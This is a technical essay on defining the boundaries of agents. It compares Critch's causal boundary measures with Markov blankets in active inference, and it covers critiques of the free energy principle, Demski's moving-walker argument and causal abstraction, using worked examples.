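A bacterial spore is a harder case because, for most of its existence, it preserves itself in much the same way as a rock. *Early activation of bioenergetic metabolism powers bacterial spore germination* (Gupta, Caldbeck and colleagues, 2025) notes that spores can survive for thousands of years and then become growing cells in about an hour. *Dry versus wet dormancy* describes how a dormant spore's core is low in water and resembles glass, which suppresses chemical reactions but preserves the ability to restart.

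A spore also has a kind of memory. A brief pulse of nutrients leads more spores to germinate after a second pulse. *Thioflavin-T does not report on electrochemical potential and memory* (Li, He and colleagues, 2023) disputes a proposed electrical explanation for this effect, but not the effect itself. A decision rule can represent the memory because it takes the viscera into account. It can also represent random waking, which *From dividing to dormant* lists as another way microbes reactivate.

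Description error barely reflects the spore's response to nutrients. Suppose nutrients arrive at one step in a million, and the spore then always wakes. A rule that ignores nutrients and gives a one-in-a-million chance of waking at every step has an error of only about 0.00002 bits per step. The rule is therefore almost perfect on average, even though it omits everything lifelike about the spore. Exposing the spore to nutrients would immediately reveal the mistake.

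A company passes the causal test, because it would soon dissolve if nobody paid the bills. Its boundary depends more on roles than on objects. An accountant is part of the viscera while approving a budget and part of the environment while at dinner. News that staff hear at dinner can affect the next day's decisions without passing through any official channel, so infiltration is probably high. A company can also decide to close, in which case an accurate decision rule predicts that the company will cease to exist.

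### Systems that build themselves

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis, under which an agent's own processes must make its boundary. A cell meets this requirement because it builds its membrane. A rock doesn't build its surface, and a thermostat is made in a factory, so neither meets it.

Smithe and Gavranović (2019), in *Behavioral Mereology*, propose a more abstract version, in which an autopoietic system behaves in ways that ensure its compatibility with its environment. Two behaviours are compatible if they can occur together in the whole, and one behaviour ensures another if the first can't occur without the second. For example, the foxes in an ecosystem must ensure that some rabbits survive, or the foxes will starve. Smithe and Gavranović apply the idea to cells, corporations and political parties, but leave open how to draw the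 boundary between such a system and its environment.

Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, shows why repair matters in cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all follow one simple update rule. He calls a region autonomous if changes made inside it reach some later region in full, while changes to a collar of cells around it have almost no effect on that later region. Because this version of the Markov blanket is defined by interventions, a weak boundary can't appear strong just because the environment is quiet.

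Under the parity rule, where a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of its four neighbours are 1, every region of the same shape does equally well on this test, so the rule has no preferred individuals. If a membrane is added as cells in a special state, random changes to the region almost always break it open. If the automaton's laws make the membrane permanent, the enclosed regions are already determined by which cells can influence which, and measuring information adds nothing. Doubrovinski concludes that a non-trivial example needs a breakable membrane that the system repairs. Constructing an automaton in which such membranes provably pick out the enclosed regions is an open problem.

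Self-production might not be enough for agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson call a system autonomous if it regenerates the structures that constrain it, and an agent if it also adjusts how it interacts with its environment by anticipating possible futures. Under their definitions, a cell that could only repair its membrane would be autonomous but not an agent.

### Carrying information into the future

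Krakauer and colleagues don't require an individual to have a membrane, because they want to count colonies and cultural systems as individuals. In the 2020 version of their theory, an individual carries information from its past into its future. Let S and E be the present states of the system and its environment, and S′ the system's next state. They call $I(S';S)$ organismal individuality. Colonial individuality, $I(S';S\mid E)$, counts only what S adds to a prediction of S′ from E. The third measure, environmental determination, is $I(S';E\mid S)$, which resembles Critch's infiltration.

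The rock scores higher on these measures than the sealed cell. If we treat the cell's V, A and P as one system, environmental determination is one bit, as before. The cell's present state determines the other two of its three next bits, so both kinds of individuality are two bits. A rock modelled as three frozen bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, has three bits of both kinds of individuality and no environmental determination. Krakauer and colleagues recognise this difficulty and remark that a system completely insensitive to its environment is not adaptive in any real sense. In their 2014 preprint, they had proposed to distinguish biological from merely physical cases by also requiring robustness, meaning mechanisms that monitor internal states and correct deviations.

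Both measures of individuality also stay the same or rise whenever we enlarge the system, so they can't by themselves determine where to stop enlarging it. The authors suggest adding a penalty for size. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems*, which looks for individuals among the species of model ecosystems, restates the criterion so that a group counts as an individual if it predicts its own future better than any of its parts do and any addition makes the prediction worse. This provides a stopping point, but a block of unchanging matter still predicts its own future very well.

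### Information needed for survival

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, test whether a system's information about its environment helps it persist. They scramble the correlations between the system and its environment and see whether the system becomes less likely to continue existing.

If we swap rocks between fields, about as many will have crumbled a year later as if we had left them alone. If we move hurricanes to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air, they will be in much the same condition an hour later. But if we move birds that have hidden food for the winter to random forests, more of them will die, because the information that was keeping them alive, their memory of where the food is, doesn't match their new environment.

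The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount of correlation that we can leave in place without reducing survival. If a bird's memory contains one bit about where its food is and one bit about something irrelevant, only the first is semantic. Information can also be harmful, as when a mutant bacterium detects food and swims away from it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information.

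This test handles most of the five cases well. The rock scores close to zero, and the flame probably does too, like the hurricane. Scrambling a thermostat's readings makes the room uncomfortable but does not shorten the thermostat's life. A company that lost track of its customers and debts would be in serious trouble. The spore's score depends on the period we choose. Its information makes no difference over a dry year, but if the period includes both droughts and times when nutrients are abundant, waking at the wrong time could kill it.

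The result also depends on the initial probabilities and on how we divide the world into system and environment. Kolchinsky and Wolpert propose searching for the divisions and timescales that maximise semantic information, which would identify agents automatically, but they leave this for future work. Their usual measure of continued existence is low entropy, which means the system stays within a narrow range of states. Low entropy is necessary for a system to stay reliably in a small set of living states, but it isn't sufficient, since a flock of birds frozen solid would also have low entropy. The framework allows other measures, but someone then has to specify which states count as survival.

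### Membranes and viability regimes

A distinction from the 2024 workshops on boundaries helps to relate these accounts. A membrane separates an agent's body from its environment, and a viability regime is the range of states in which the body survives. Either can be breached without the other. A surgeon can open a patient's skin while keeping temperature, blood pressure and oxygen within safe limits, and a fever can take a patient outside those limits without breaking the skin.

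Critch's conditions (b) and (c) describe a membrane, and condition (d) introduces a viability regime without specifying it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method needs a measure of viability but no membrane, and they consider it an advantage that the method doesn't require a division into sensors and effectors. In the example of the cell that stores food, the wall is the membrane, and a store of one to three units is the viability regime. A cell with an empty store has left its viability regime even if its wall is intact.

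## Markov blankets in active inference

Active inference is a theory of perception and action that Friston developed from work on the brain. According to the theory, both perception and action reduce variational free energy, which measures how poorly a set of beliefs accounts for sensory input. For example, someone who sees a dim shape can reduce it by looking harder or by switching on the light. The theory rests on a much more general mathematical argument, the free energy principle, according to which we can describe the inside of any physical system with a Markov blanket as making inferences about the outside. Friston thus tries to derive from the boundary something similar to the decision-making that Critch adds to his definition as a separate condition.

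### From missing links to a blanket

Friston set out the construction at length in *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019). The state x of a system and its surroundings changes continuously according to a Langevin equation,

$$\dot{x} = f(x) + \omega,$$

where f, the flow, is the direction and speed in which the state tends to move, and ω is random noise. Friston divides x into internal, active, sensory and external states, which correspond to Critch's V, A, P and E. Each part's flow can depend on only three of the four:

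$$f_E(E,P,A),\qquad f_P(E,P,A),\qquad f_A(P,A,V),\qquad f_V(P,A,V).$$

So V cannot directly influence P or E, and E cannot directly influence A or V. These are the same four influences that Critch rules out, but in continuous time. Friston's school calls this arrangement sparse coupling.

Friston also assumes a steady state, in which the probability of finding the system in each state no longer changes, although the system keeps moving from one state to another. A river at constant level is in a steady state in this sense, even though water is always running through it. For such a system we can write the flow as

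$$f(x) = (Q-\Gamma)\,\nabla \Im(x), \qquad \Im(x) = -\ln p(x).$$

The quantity ℑ is called surprisal, and it is high for improbable states. The Γ term pushes the system towards more probable states, which offsets the scattering by the noise. The Q term moves the system among equally probable states, like a marble circling a bowl at constant height. This circulation is called solenoidal flow, and it occurs in any system kept out of equilibrium by energy.

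Finally, the theory requires V and E to be independent given the present values of P and A:

$$p(E,V \mid P,A) = p(E \mid P,A)\,p(V \mid P,A).$$

If this condition holds, an observer who knows the state of the whole boundary at one instant can learn nothing more about the inside at that instant by looking at the outside. A system with only three variables can be sparsely coupled and still lack this independence, although early presentations treated the independence as a consequence of sparse coupling.

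### A chain with no direct link

Suppose E fluctuates around zero, P follows E, and V follows P:

$$dE=-E\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW_1,\qquad dP=(E-P)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW_2,\qquad dV=(P-V)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW_3.$$

The three noise terms are independent. This system has no active boundary, and E affects V only through P, so the coupling is as sparse as Friston requires.

In the steady state, the average of every product of two variables must stay constant. The average of E × P, for example, changes at a rate equal to the average of E² minus twice the average of E × P. Since the average of E² is 1, the average of E × P must be 1/2. Continuing in this way gives variances of 1 for E, 3/2 for P and 15/8 for V, and covariances of 1/2 for E and P, 7/8 for P and V, and 1/4 for E and V. The covariance of E and V given P is therefore

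$$\frac14-\frac{\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac78}{\tfrac32}=-\frac1{24}.$$

If P were an exact blanket, this would be zero. It is negative because V lags behind P, and the present value of P doesn't show whether P has been rising or falling. If we know the present value of P and then learn that E is high, E has probably been pulling P upwards, so P was probably lower a moment ago, and V still reflects that lower value.

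P is still close to being a blanket, though. E and V share about 0.017 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), but only about 0.0008 nats given P. The approximation is better when the links are weaker. If P responds to E, and V to P, half as strongly, the covariance of E and V given P shrinks from −1/24 to −1/288.

Knowing the whole history of P removes the remaining dependence between V and E, because V is a weighted average of P's past values plus noise independent of E.

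The chain also passes Critch's test if we make it a discrete-time process in which the next V depends only on the current V, the current P and fresh noise. Infiltration is then exactly zero, so the boundary is perfect under Critch's definition, even though it is slightly leaky under the snapshot test.

The two definitions can also disagree in the other direction. Suppose we add a weak direct link from E to V, so that

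$$dV=(P+\tfrac18E-V)\,dt+\sqrt2\,dW_3.$$

The covariance of E and V given P is now exactly zero, because the direct push cancels the effect of the lag. P is therefore a perfect blanket in the snapshot sense, even though the environment bypasses it. Critch's infiltration is above zero for this system, which correctly reflects the bypass.

However, as with the leaky cell, Critch's result for the original chain depends on the length of the time step. If the chain runs in continuous time and we observe it once per unit of time, some influence passes from E through P to V between observations, and infiltration is about 0.013 nats per step, about seventeen times the dependence in the snapshot. If we observe the chain ten times as often, infiltration falls to about 0.00005 nats per step. The time step therefore determines under which of the two definitions the chain appears better sealed.

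We could avoid choosing a step length by measuring infiltration per unit of time as the steps become shorter. This rate approaches zero for the original chain and about 0.003 nats for the chain with the direct link. This method works only if the world, or our model of it, runs in continuous time.

### What the inside believes

A Markov blanket only separates internal variables from external ones. To interpret the internal variables as holding beliefs about the external ones, Friston's school uses the fact that each blanket state has both a most likely internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If the map from blanket states to most likely internal states is injective, meaning that different blanket states always have different most likely internal states, then the most likely internal state identifies the blanket state and therefore the distribution over external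 states.

In the original chain, the most likely V is 7/12 of P, and the most likely E is a third of P. When P is 1.2, for instance, these are 0.7 and 0.4. An internal value of 0.7 therefore represents the belief that E is around 0.4, with a variance of 5/6.

Variational free energy measures how good such a belief is. For a belief q about the environment, it is

$$F=-\ln p(P,A)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(E)\,\|\,p(E\mid P,A)\big).$$

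The first term is how surprising the present state of the boundary is. The second is the difference between the belief and the exact Bayesian posterior over E given that state. Changing the belief can reduce only the second term, while actions can reduce the first by producing less surprising boundary states.

The interpretation therefore needs several conditions besides a blanket. The map must be injective, which in linear systems generally means that the inside has at least as many variables as the boundary. The belief that the inside represents must match the result of Bayesian inference. The inside must also move in a direction that reduces free energy, which earlier versions of the theory ensured by restricting solenoidal flow.

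Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) point out in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* that the map can exist without a blanket. In our chain, for example, the map exists although P is not an exact blanket. Finding that an inside tracks an outside in this way is therefore not evidence that we have drawn the boundary in the right place.

### Two mathematical critiques

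Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, divide a 2013 argument by Friston into six steps and check each one. They find that some publications define the blanket by the missing couplings and others by independence in the steady state, and that neither condition implies the other.

In one of their counterexamples, four variables each return towards zero on their own, and every coupling that Friston allows has a strength of −2/3. The inside and outside still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the boundary. In another example, they add a coupling of about −0.08 in each of the four places where Friston forbids one, which makes the inside and outside exactly independent given the boundary.

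Biehl and colleagues' most serious objection is to the free energy lemma, which connects motion with belief. According to the lemma, the internal states encode some belief about the outside, and the internal and active states always move as if they were reducing that belief's free energy. Their counterexamples are systems that meet both blanket conditions but for which no such belief exists.

Even where a suitable belief exists, it can be badly wrong. Friston's proof required the second term of the free energy to have zero slope as the internal and active states vary. He inferred that the term itself must be zero, but a term can have zero slope without being zero. Biehl and colleagues give a system in which the slope is zero everywhere while the difference between the belief and the correct Bayesian conclusion is as large as we like. The system moves exactly as the lemma requires, but we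 can't infer from this whether its beliefs are accurate.

Later versions of the theory avoid these counterexamples by assigning the belief to the most likely inside for a given boundary state, as in the example where V is 0.7, but the actual inside may be quite different. In our chain, V varies around its most likely value with a variance of about 1.4, so a V of 0.7 can easily occur when P is zero or negative. Knowing the actual V reduces the variance of our estimate of E by only about 3 per cent, while knowing P reduces it by about 17 per cent. Biehl and colleagues observe that when the blanket condition holds, the inside can never predict the outside better than the boundary does, so they question whether it is the inside that holds the beliefs.

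The critics dispute the claim that matters most for a theory of boundaries, that agents which minimise free energy emerge wherever there is a Markov blanket. They don't conclude that the free energy principle is beyond repair, and their objections don't affect the many models of behaviour in which researchers simply assume that an agent minimises free energy and work out what it would do.

Aguilera and colleagues ask how often the assumptions hold in the simplest suitable systems, which are linear and weakly coupled. To a first approximation, sparse coupling gives a blanket. To a second approximation, the inside and outside become dependent if the same boundary variable acts on both, unless several such effects cancel. The original chain avoids this problem because P acts on V but not on E, which helps explain why P is so close to being a blanket. Friston's scheme, however, allows boundary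 variables to act on both the inside and the outside, and few such systems have an exact blanket.

The restriction on solenoidal flow is harder to satisfy. If there is no circulation between the four parts, they must influence each other symmetrically. But organisms and their surroundings often affect each other asymmetrically. Light from a lamp changes the eye, for example, but the eye has no comparable effect on the lamp. Biehl and colleagues reach a similar result for a version of the theory that combines sparse coupling with a ban on circulation between the boundary and either side. In this version, the sensory states can affect the internal states only through the active states, and the active states can't act directly on the environment.

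Aguilera and colleagues also argue that the theory confuses the average rate at which E changes when the boundary is in a given state with the rate at which our best guess about E changes as the boundary moves. When P is 1.2 in the chain, E falls at an average rate of 0.4, but our best guess about E falls at an average rate of only about 0.27, and the noise in P also moves that guess up and down. In their simulations, a variable that followed the first rate wandered off at random, while the best guess did not.

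In some later publications, Friston says the inference occurs only on average over many repetitions. Aguilera and colleagues compare this to saying that a population's actions maximise fitness on average, which reveals little about what any one animal will do next. Their calculations cover only linear systems with weak couplings. They expect more problems with stronger couplings and nonlinear systems, but do not prove this for nonlinear systems in general.

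### Near-blankets in large systems

*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020), a reply from Friston's side to an earlier version of Biehl's critique, states that the principle applies only to blankets that arise from sparse coupling. It acknowledges that the early formulations had not made this explicit. This condition excludes systems that have a blanket only because someone tuned a forbidden coupling, such as our chain with the direct link. The reply also rules out circulation between the internal and active states on one side and the sensory and external states on the other. That also excludes the original chain, since the one-way influence of P on V produces such circulation. Neither chain is therefore a counterexample to the principle, but the principle also does not cover a sensor that simply feeds an interior.

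Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, accept that sparse coupling doesn't guarantee a blanket. For systems whose steady state is a normal distribution, they derive that there is a blanket exactly when a certain sum is zero. Each term in the sum is the circulation between the outside and some other variable, multiplied by that variable's statistical dependence on the inside. They suggest that most of the terms would be zero in large systems whose parts interact only with their neighbours. Whether real systems are like this is an open question, and they note that calling blankets rare or common assumes a view of which systems are typical.

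Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Weak Markov Blankets in High-Dimensional, Sparsely-Coupled Random Dynamical Systems*, turns this sum into a "blanket index". An index of zero means an exact blanket, and a small index means a weak one. The main theorem says that large systems probably have a small index. For a system with n variables, the probability that the index for one internal and one external variable exceeds a fraction ε of its maximum possible size is less than

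$$2e^{-\frac12(n-1)\varepsilon^2}.$$

If ε is 0.1, this formula's upper bound on the probability is greater than 1 for a system with 100 variables, so it is uninformative. With 10,000 variables, the probability is below 10⁻²⁰.

This result is weaker than it looks, because the index is small only relative to its maximum, which grows with the system. If we add up 100 numbers, each randomly 1 or −1, the total will typically be about 10 away from zero, which is 10 per cent of the maximum. With 10,000 numbers, it will typically be about 100 away, which is only 1 per cent of the maximum. So the index can grow in absolute size while shrinking relative to its maximum. Sakthivadivel acknowledges that the result concerns relative size. The proof also assumes that the terms average out to zero and are at most partly dependent on each other. The argument for a zero average is that quick interactions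 cancel out when we observe a system over longer times, which is plausible for some systems but is not a law of physics.

Others have stated the result more strongly. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) concludes that essentially all physical systems have blankets and that Aguilera's results show only that blankets are rare in small systems. Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, calls the conjecture mathematically proven but notes that it concerns "soft blankets" that let some things through. Heins, with Aguilera and two others, found in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) that sparse connections don't guarantee a blanket in two standard models. Sakthivadivel interprets the same results as evidence that weak blankets do appear in such systems.

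If Markov blankets are everywhere, identifying an agent would require some criterion besides having a blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) notes that the number of blankets in a system grows combinatorially with the number of its components. A cell in a pond would then have a blanket, but so would a vast number of arbitrary collections of molecules.

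### Blankets made of histories

Virgo, Rosas and Biehl (2022) offer a more promising reply in *Embracing sensorimotor history*. They argue that there is rarely any reason to expect the inside and outside to be independent given only the present state of the senses and muscles. But under mild assumptions, the two are independent given the whole history of those states. For example, after someone shuts a book, their eyes no longer show what they read, but a complete record of what reached their eyes would include it.

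Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, rebuild the free energy principle on this basis. They assign probabilities to paths (whole trajectories through time) and don't assume a steady state. This matters because organisms grow, age and die. Ramstead concedes that critics are largely right about the limits of the steady-state version. Lancelot Da Costa's thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024), defines the boundary between an organism and its environment as a Markov blanket over paths.

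For paths, sparse coupling does imply the separation, as long as the noise in each part is independent. No part's flow depends on both V and E, so no boundary variable is a collider that the inside and the outside both directly influence. Conditioning on the boundary's history therefore blocks every route between them without creating a new dependence. The table below compares the three tests on the two versions of the chain.

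| Test | What must be independent | No direct link from E to V | Weak direct link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snapshot in the steady state | V and E now, given P now | Fails slightly (0.0008 nats) | Passes exactly |
| Paths | The histories of V and E, given the history of P | Passes exactly | Fails |
| Critch's infiltration, with ever shorter steps | The next V and the present E, given the present V and P | Passes in the limit | Fails (0.003 nats per unit of time) |

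The path test and Critch's test agree on both chains. Critch doesn't need the history of P because he conditions on the present V, which already reflects any effect that history has had on the inside. Moving to paths has therefore brought Friston's boundary much closer to Critch's.

It has also made the boundary less like a physical object. A cell membrane exists at one moment, but its history may not have been recorded. Estimating dependence given a whole history also takes far more data than it does given a snapshot, though much of the history is usually redundant. In our chain, a single number separates V from E. It is an average of P's past values in which the weight halves with every 0.7 units of time into the past.

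Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, had already proposed building boundaries from summaries like this. Their method groups together all past trajectories that lead to the same predictions about the future, which gives the simplest description of the past that still predicts as well as the full record. They use these summaries as the sensory and active variables, which lets them identify a loop of perception and action directly from data. The summaries are certain to reflect causes only if we observe the whole system. Otherwise, they show only what helps with prediction, and a hidden common cause could produce the same pattern.

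The belief interpretation still needs an injective map, now from the boundary's path to the most likely internal path. Friston and colleagues argue that, for nonlinear systems, many of the possible maps between path spaces are injective. This makes the assumption reasonable but doesn't establish it for any particular organism. Their derivation also describes a path by its position, velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives at one moment, which requires smooth noise and, in nonlinear systems, is accurate only over short times.

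They are also more cautious about what a blanket implies. They classify a system without active states as "inert", and nobody outside it could observe whether its interior was inferring anything. Our chain is inert because V affects nothing. Even for active systems, they claim only that the interior looks as if it were making inferences.

### Why Critch doesn't use active inference

*«Boundaries», Part 3a* describes its picture of the physical world as very similar to Friston's. After finishing a second draft, Critch found a diagram nearly identical to one of his own in a 2022 book on active inference by Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston. He nevertheless built his definition from scratch, using Pearl's approach to causation, because he couldn't tell from Friston's writings what counts as a decision, an inference or an action. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* also calls it a crucial mistake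 to assume that living systems minimise free energy, and gives three reasons, none of which is an objection to the boundary itself.

One reason is that many organisms satisfice, or settle for what is good enough. Defenders of active inference can reply that minimisation, in their sense, doesn't require an organism to compare options. In the version based on paths, a system minimises the improbability of its path, so the minimising path is the most probable one. A bird that always takes the first adequate nesting site has a most probable path too. This reply answers the objection but makes the principle less informative, because a careful optimiser and a careless satisficer both follow it. Critch's decision rules are just as permissive unless we limit which rules are allowed.

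Critch also objects that the assumption of energy minimisation overlooks collective bargaining, which can let organisms save energy for other goals. A defender can point out that variational free energy measures information, in nats, rather than the energy in food. It is named for the resemblance between its formula and one in physics. An animal can burn many calories while keeping its variational free energy low.

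The theory also allows for other goals. When an organism plans ahead, the relevant quantity is expected free energy, the expected cost of a course of action minus the information it is likely to provide. Cost here means how unusual the resulting sensations would be for that organism, so it can represent almost any settled preference. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) derives this quantity by assuming that a system's own path and the path of its surroundings together fully determine its sensations.

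But this reply doesn't answer the part of the objection about bargaining. If Ann and Ben each minimise their own expected free energy, we still don't know how they should divide 100 dollars, or what each is entitled to if the talks fail (the disagreement point). Critch wanted boundaries to help determine the disagreement point, and neither person's free energy provides it.

His remaining reason is that organisms probably exist because they tend to keep themselves functioning as decision-makers, not because they minimise surprise. The two explanations are closer than they seem, because Friston defines surprise relative to the states characteristic of the system. A fish on a beach is in a very surprising state for a fish, so a fish that avoids surprise stays in the water and survives.

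The two accounts still differ when an organism's typical behaviour doesn't preserve it. A Pacific salmon swims upstream, spawns and dies. Because this is typical of such salmon, its path is unsurprising to the end, but that path does not keep it functioning as a decision-maker.

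## Agents that move: can a fixed blanket follow them?

Agents that move, such as a salmon swimming upstream, raise a more basic problem for Markov blankets. If a model's variables describe small regions of the river, the salmon passes from one variable to another, and its route depends on what it senses. Abram Demski's *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023) argues that a blanket therefore can't be the boundary of such an agent. Demski credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

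### The argument

1. We start with a causal graph of the world that doesn't mention agents. Each node describes the contents of one small region of space at one time.
2. A Markov blanket is a set of these nodes. The graph and its probabilities determine which sets qualify, before anyone learns what actually happened.
3. An agent's direction and speed depend on what it senses, so the same graph allows for many different paths.
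4. A set of nodes large enough to cover every path also contains regions where the agent isn't. Any smaller set misses the agent in some histories.
5. So no set of nodes contains the agent and only the agent.

The argument doesn't apply to agents that stay still or move in a completely predictable way, but few things we would call agents do either.

A fixed set does badly when the agent is a walker on a line of numbered places, each with a lamp. The walker starts at place 0. At every step, each lamp shows "left" or "right" according to a fresh toss of a fair coin, and the walker looks at the lamp where it is standing and moves one place in that direction.

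After ten steps, the walker could be at any of 11 places. Between the start and the tenth step, it could occupy 66 combinations of place and time, but it occupies only 11 of them, so a blanket around all 66 includes 55 that are empty. After 100 steps, the walker fills only about 2 per cent of such a blanket. We could instead draw the blanket around a single path, but the walker has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of following any given path for ten steps.

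On this line, each place directly affects only itself and its neighbours at the next step. By Pearl's rule, every node then has a small blanket: three nodes one step earlier, three nodes one step later, and the two nearest places on each side at the same step. This is true of empty places as well as occupied ones, so the trouble isn't a shortage of blankets.

Demski argues that we can't draw the blanket after watching where the walker goes, because a blanket is a fact about the probabilities before we know the values. Once we know the complete state of the world, nothing is uncertain, so everything is trivially independent of everything else and any set of nodes qualifies. Learning only the walker's path doesn't help either. The walker always obeys the lamps, so its path reveals every signal it received. Given the path, those signals carry no further information, and the walker appears to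 perceive nothing.

Demski saw that one could solve this by giving the model a node for the agent at each moment, wherever the agent is. But anyone who can build that model has already found the agent and doesn't need a blanket to locate it.

The thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) had already looked for structures that vary from one history to another. Its basic notion is a pattern, which assigns values to some of the model's variables. For example, "walker at place 0, then place 1, then place 0 again" is a pattern that occurs in some histories and not in others. A pattern can therefore follow the walker, but a single pattern can't be a Markov blanket, because a blanket is defined by conditional independence, which depends on the probabilities of many histories.

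### Wentworth's reply

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth replied in the comments that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. He used the term "structural Markov blanket" for a set of nodes that cuts the graph in two. More generally, a blanket can be any random variable that makes the inside and the outside independent once we know its value. "The temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is" can be part of such a blanket, even though its value comes from different nodes in different histories.

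Demski accepted this and marked the post as no longer endorsed. He later explained that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket has to relate neatly to a causal model.

Critch's measures show how much difference the reply makes. Suppose the walker now contains three bits. Its sensor P copies the lamp where it is standing, its memory V copies the sensor, and its legs A copy the memory, each with a one-step delay. The walker moves in the direction given by A. Everything else, including the walker's position, belongs to the environment E. The next V and A depend only on the present P and V, so infiltration is zero wherever the walker goes. Exfiltration is also zero, because V can affect the position only through A.

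If we instead draw the boundary around place 0 while the walker is at place 1, information leaks in, because half the time the walker steps into place 0 and brings its memory and legs with it. An observer who sees only that place 0 is empty has one bit of uncertainty about whether the walker will arrive and, half the time, two more bits about the state of its memory and legs, for an average of two bits. An observer who can also see the walker at place 1 has no uncertainty. Infiltration at this step is therefore two bits, compared with zero for the boundary that moves. By this measure, the moving boundary can be the better blanket, as long as we allow it as a candidate.

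### What the reply leaves open

Wentworth also wrote out the objection he had expected from Demski, which was that we presumably can't know which function of the model's variables is the agent's blanket unless we already know where the agent will be. Wentworth thought this was basically correct. He still believed that the boundaries of agents are Markov blankets, but concluded that the simplest version of the idea lacks an account of where the agent is.

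Demski disagreed with the objection, arguing that we can know that the temperature and lighting of the skin form part of a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Likewise, we can define "the walker's memory" before the walk begins. Demski is right that this requires no knowledge of the path, but it does require a rule for recognising a walker in a complete description of the line. Critics therefore charge that such definitions presuppose the agent.

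The same gap appeared when readers discussed an earlier version of the argument, about a grasshopper that might jump in either of two directions. One reader replied that a good model treats the grasshopper's position as a property, like its hunger or temperature, so a jump changes that property but not the boundary. Another asked how an AI system would find those properties.

Demski reported that Eisenstat was somewhat satisfied by Wentworth's reply but thought it raised further questions. Demski was more worried about causation. A blanket built from the nodes of a causal graph has the graph's arrows, while an arbitrary random variable has none. Demski had aimed the post mainly at Critch, who needs the arrows to tell input from output.

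We can't fix this by adding the skin's temperature to the graph as another node. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using an average as its example. Let Y be the average of several readings X, and let Z be Y plus some noise. Once we know Y, learning the individual readings doesn't help us predict Z. But the readings determine Y, so once we know them, learning Y doesn't help either. No causal graph with these variables as nodes can imply both independences while allowing Z to depend on X and Y.

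Their alternative uses no graph. It assumes that a set of independent random factors generates everything else, and defines a variable's history as the smallest set of factors that determines the variable. One variable comes before another if its history is contained in the other's. These definitions apply to any variable computable from the factors, including the temperature of a moving skin.

It only partly succeeds for the original walker, which obeys each lamp at once. The factors are the coin tosses. The walker's position after one step depends on one toss, and its position after two steps depends on three, because the second signal could come from the lamp at place 1 or the lamp at place −1. The first history is contained in the second, so the positions are in the right order. However, the second signal has the same three-toss history as the position it leads to, so the cause doesn't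 come strictly before its effect in the theory's ordering. In this example, the order from input to output becomes strict only if the walker sometimes stumbles at random, which adds a factor to the history of the step but not to that of the signal.

### A boundary that is a function of the world state

Critch's definition already allowed boundaries to move. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, V, A, P and E are functions of the complete world state, and they can depend on different regions of space at different times. One reader of Demski's post pointed this out, and someone predicted in reply that the point would turn out to be equivalent to Wentworth's. The argument therefore counts against treating Critch's boundary as a fixed region, but not against his definition.

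These functions also keep some of the causal structure, since each step still influences the next. Because every combination of V, A, P and E corresponds to exactly one world state, the question "what if E had been different and the rest the same?" has a definite answer.

The definition gives us a direction of influence, but it relies on interventions that may be physically bizarre or impossible to carry out. To change only the walker's position, we would have to move it instantly along the line with its memory intact. If we describe two switches by whether the first is on and whether they match, changing only the first variable means flipping both switches.

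It also gives us far too many candidates, including sets of three unconnected lamps, which nobody would call an agent. If the walker is far away, we can call one lamp V, another A and a third P. Each lamp is a fresh coin toss at every step and affects nothing but the walker, so there is no leak by either measure.

### Matching interventions at two levels

Another suggestion in the thread was to use causal abstraction, which relates a fine-grained causal model to a coarser one. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) starts with a map from fine states to coarse states. To translate an intervention on the fine variables, we take every fine state compatible with it and find the corresponding coarse states. If these are exactly the states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the matching coarse intervention sets those variables to those values. Otherwise, no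 coarse intervention matches. The coarse model is a good abstraction if intervening in the fine model and translating the outcome always gives the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the coarse model.

In one example, two advertisements influence 99 voters in three groups of 33. The coarse model records only how many people in each group vote in favour. Setting all 33 votes in a group corresponds to setting that group's total in the coarse model, but setting one person's vote has no equivalent there.

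For the walker, let the fine variables be its position and all the lamps, and let the coarse variables be its position and the signal where it is standing. Setting every lamp to "right" corresponds to setting the signal to "right", and this changes where the walker goes next. Moving the walker afterwards doesn't change the signal it has already received. We can therefore tell input from output again, even though no single lamp is the input. But switching only the lamp at place 3, the simplest physical experiment on the line, corresponds to nothing in the coarse model, because it changes the signal only if the walker is there.

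Beckers and Halpern expect the most useful abstractions to be constructive, meaning that each coarse variable summarises its own fixed group of fine variables. They also conjectured that, under minor technical conditions, an abstraction is always constructive if it holds for every fine intervention that has a coarse match and every coarse intervention matches some fine one. If so, moving agents would be a problem, because the walker's position determines which lamp counts and no fixed group of lamps can supply its signal. Eisenstat's argument would then apply again.

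*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) gives examples that go against the conjecture. In one, the fine variables are the two coordinates of a point in a plane, and the coarse variables are its coordinates along rotated axes, so each coarse variable depends on both fine ones. The walker is similar. We can set its position, its signal or both, but the signal depends on the position as well as the lamps.

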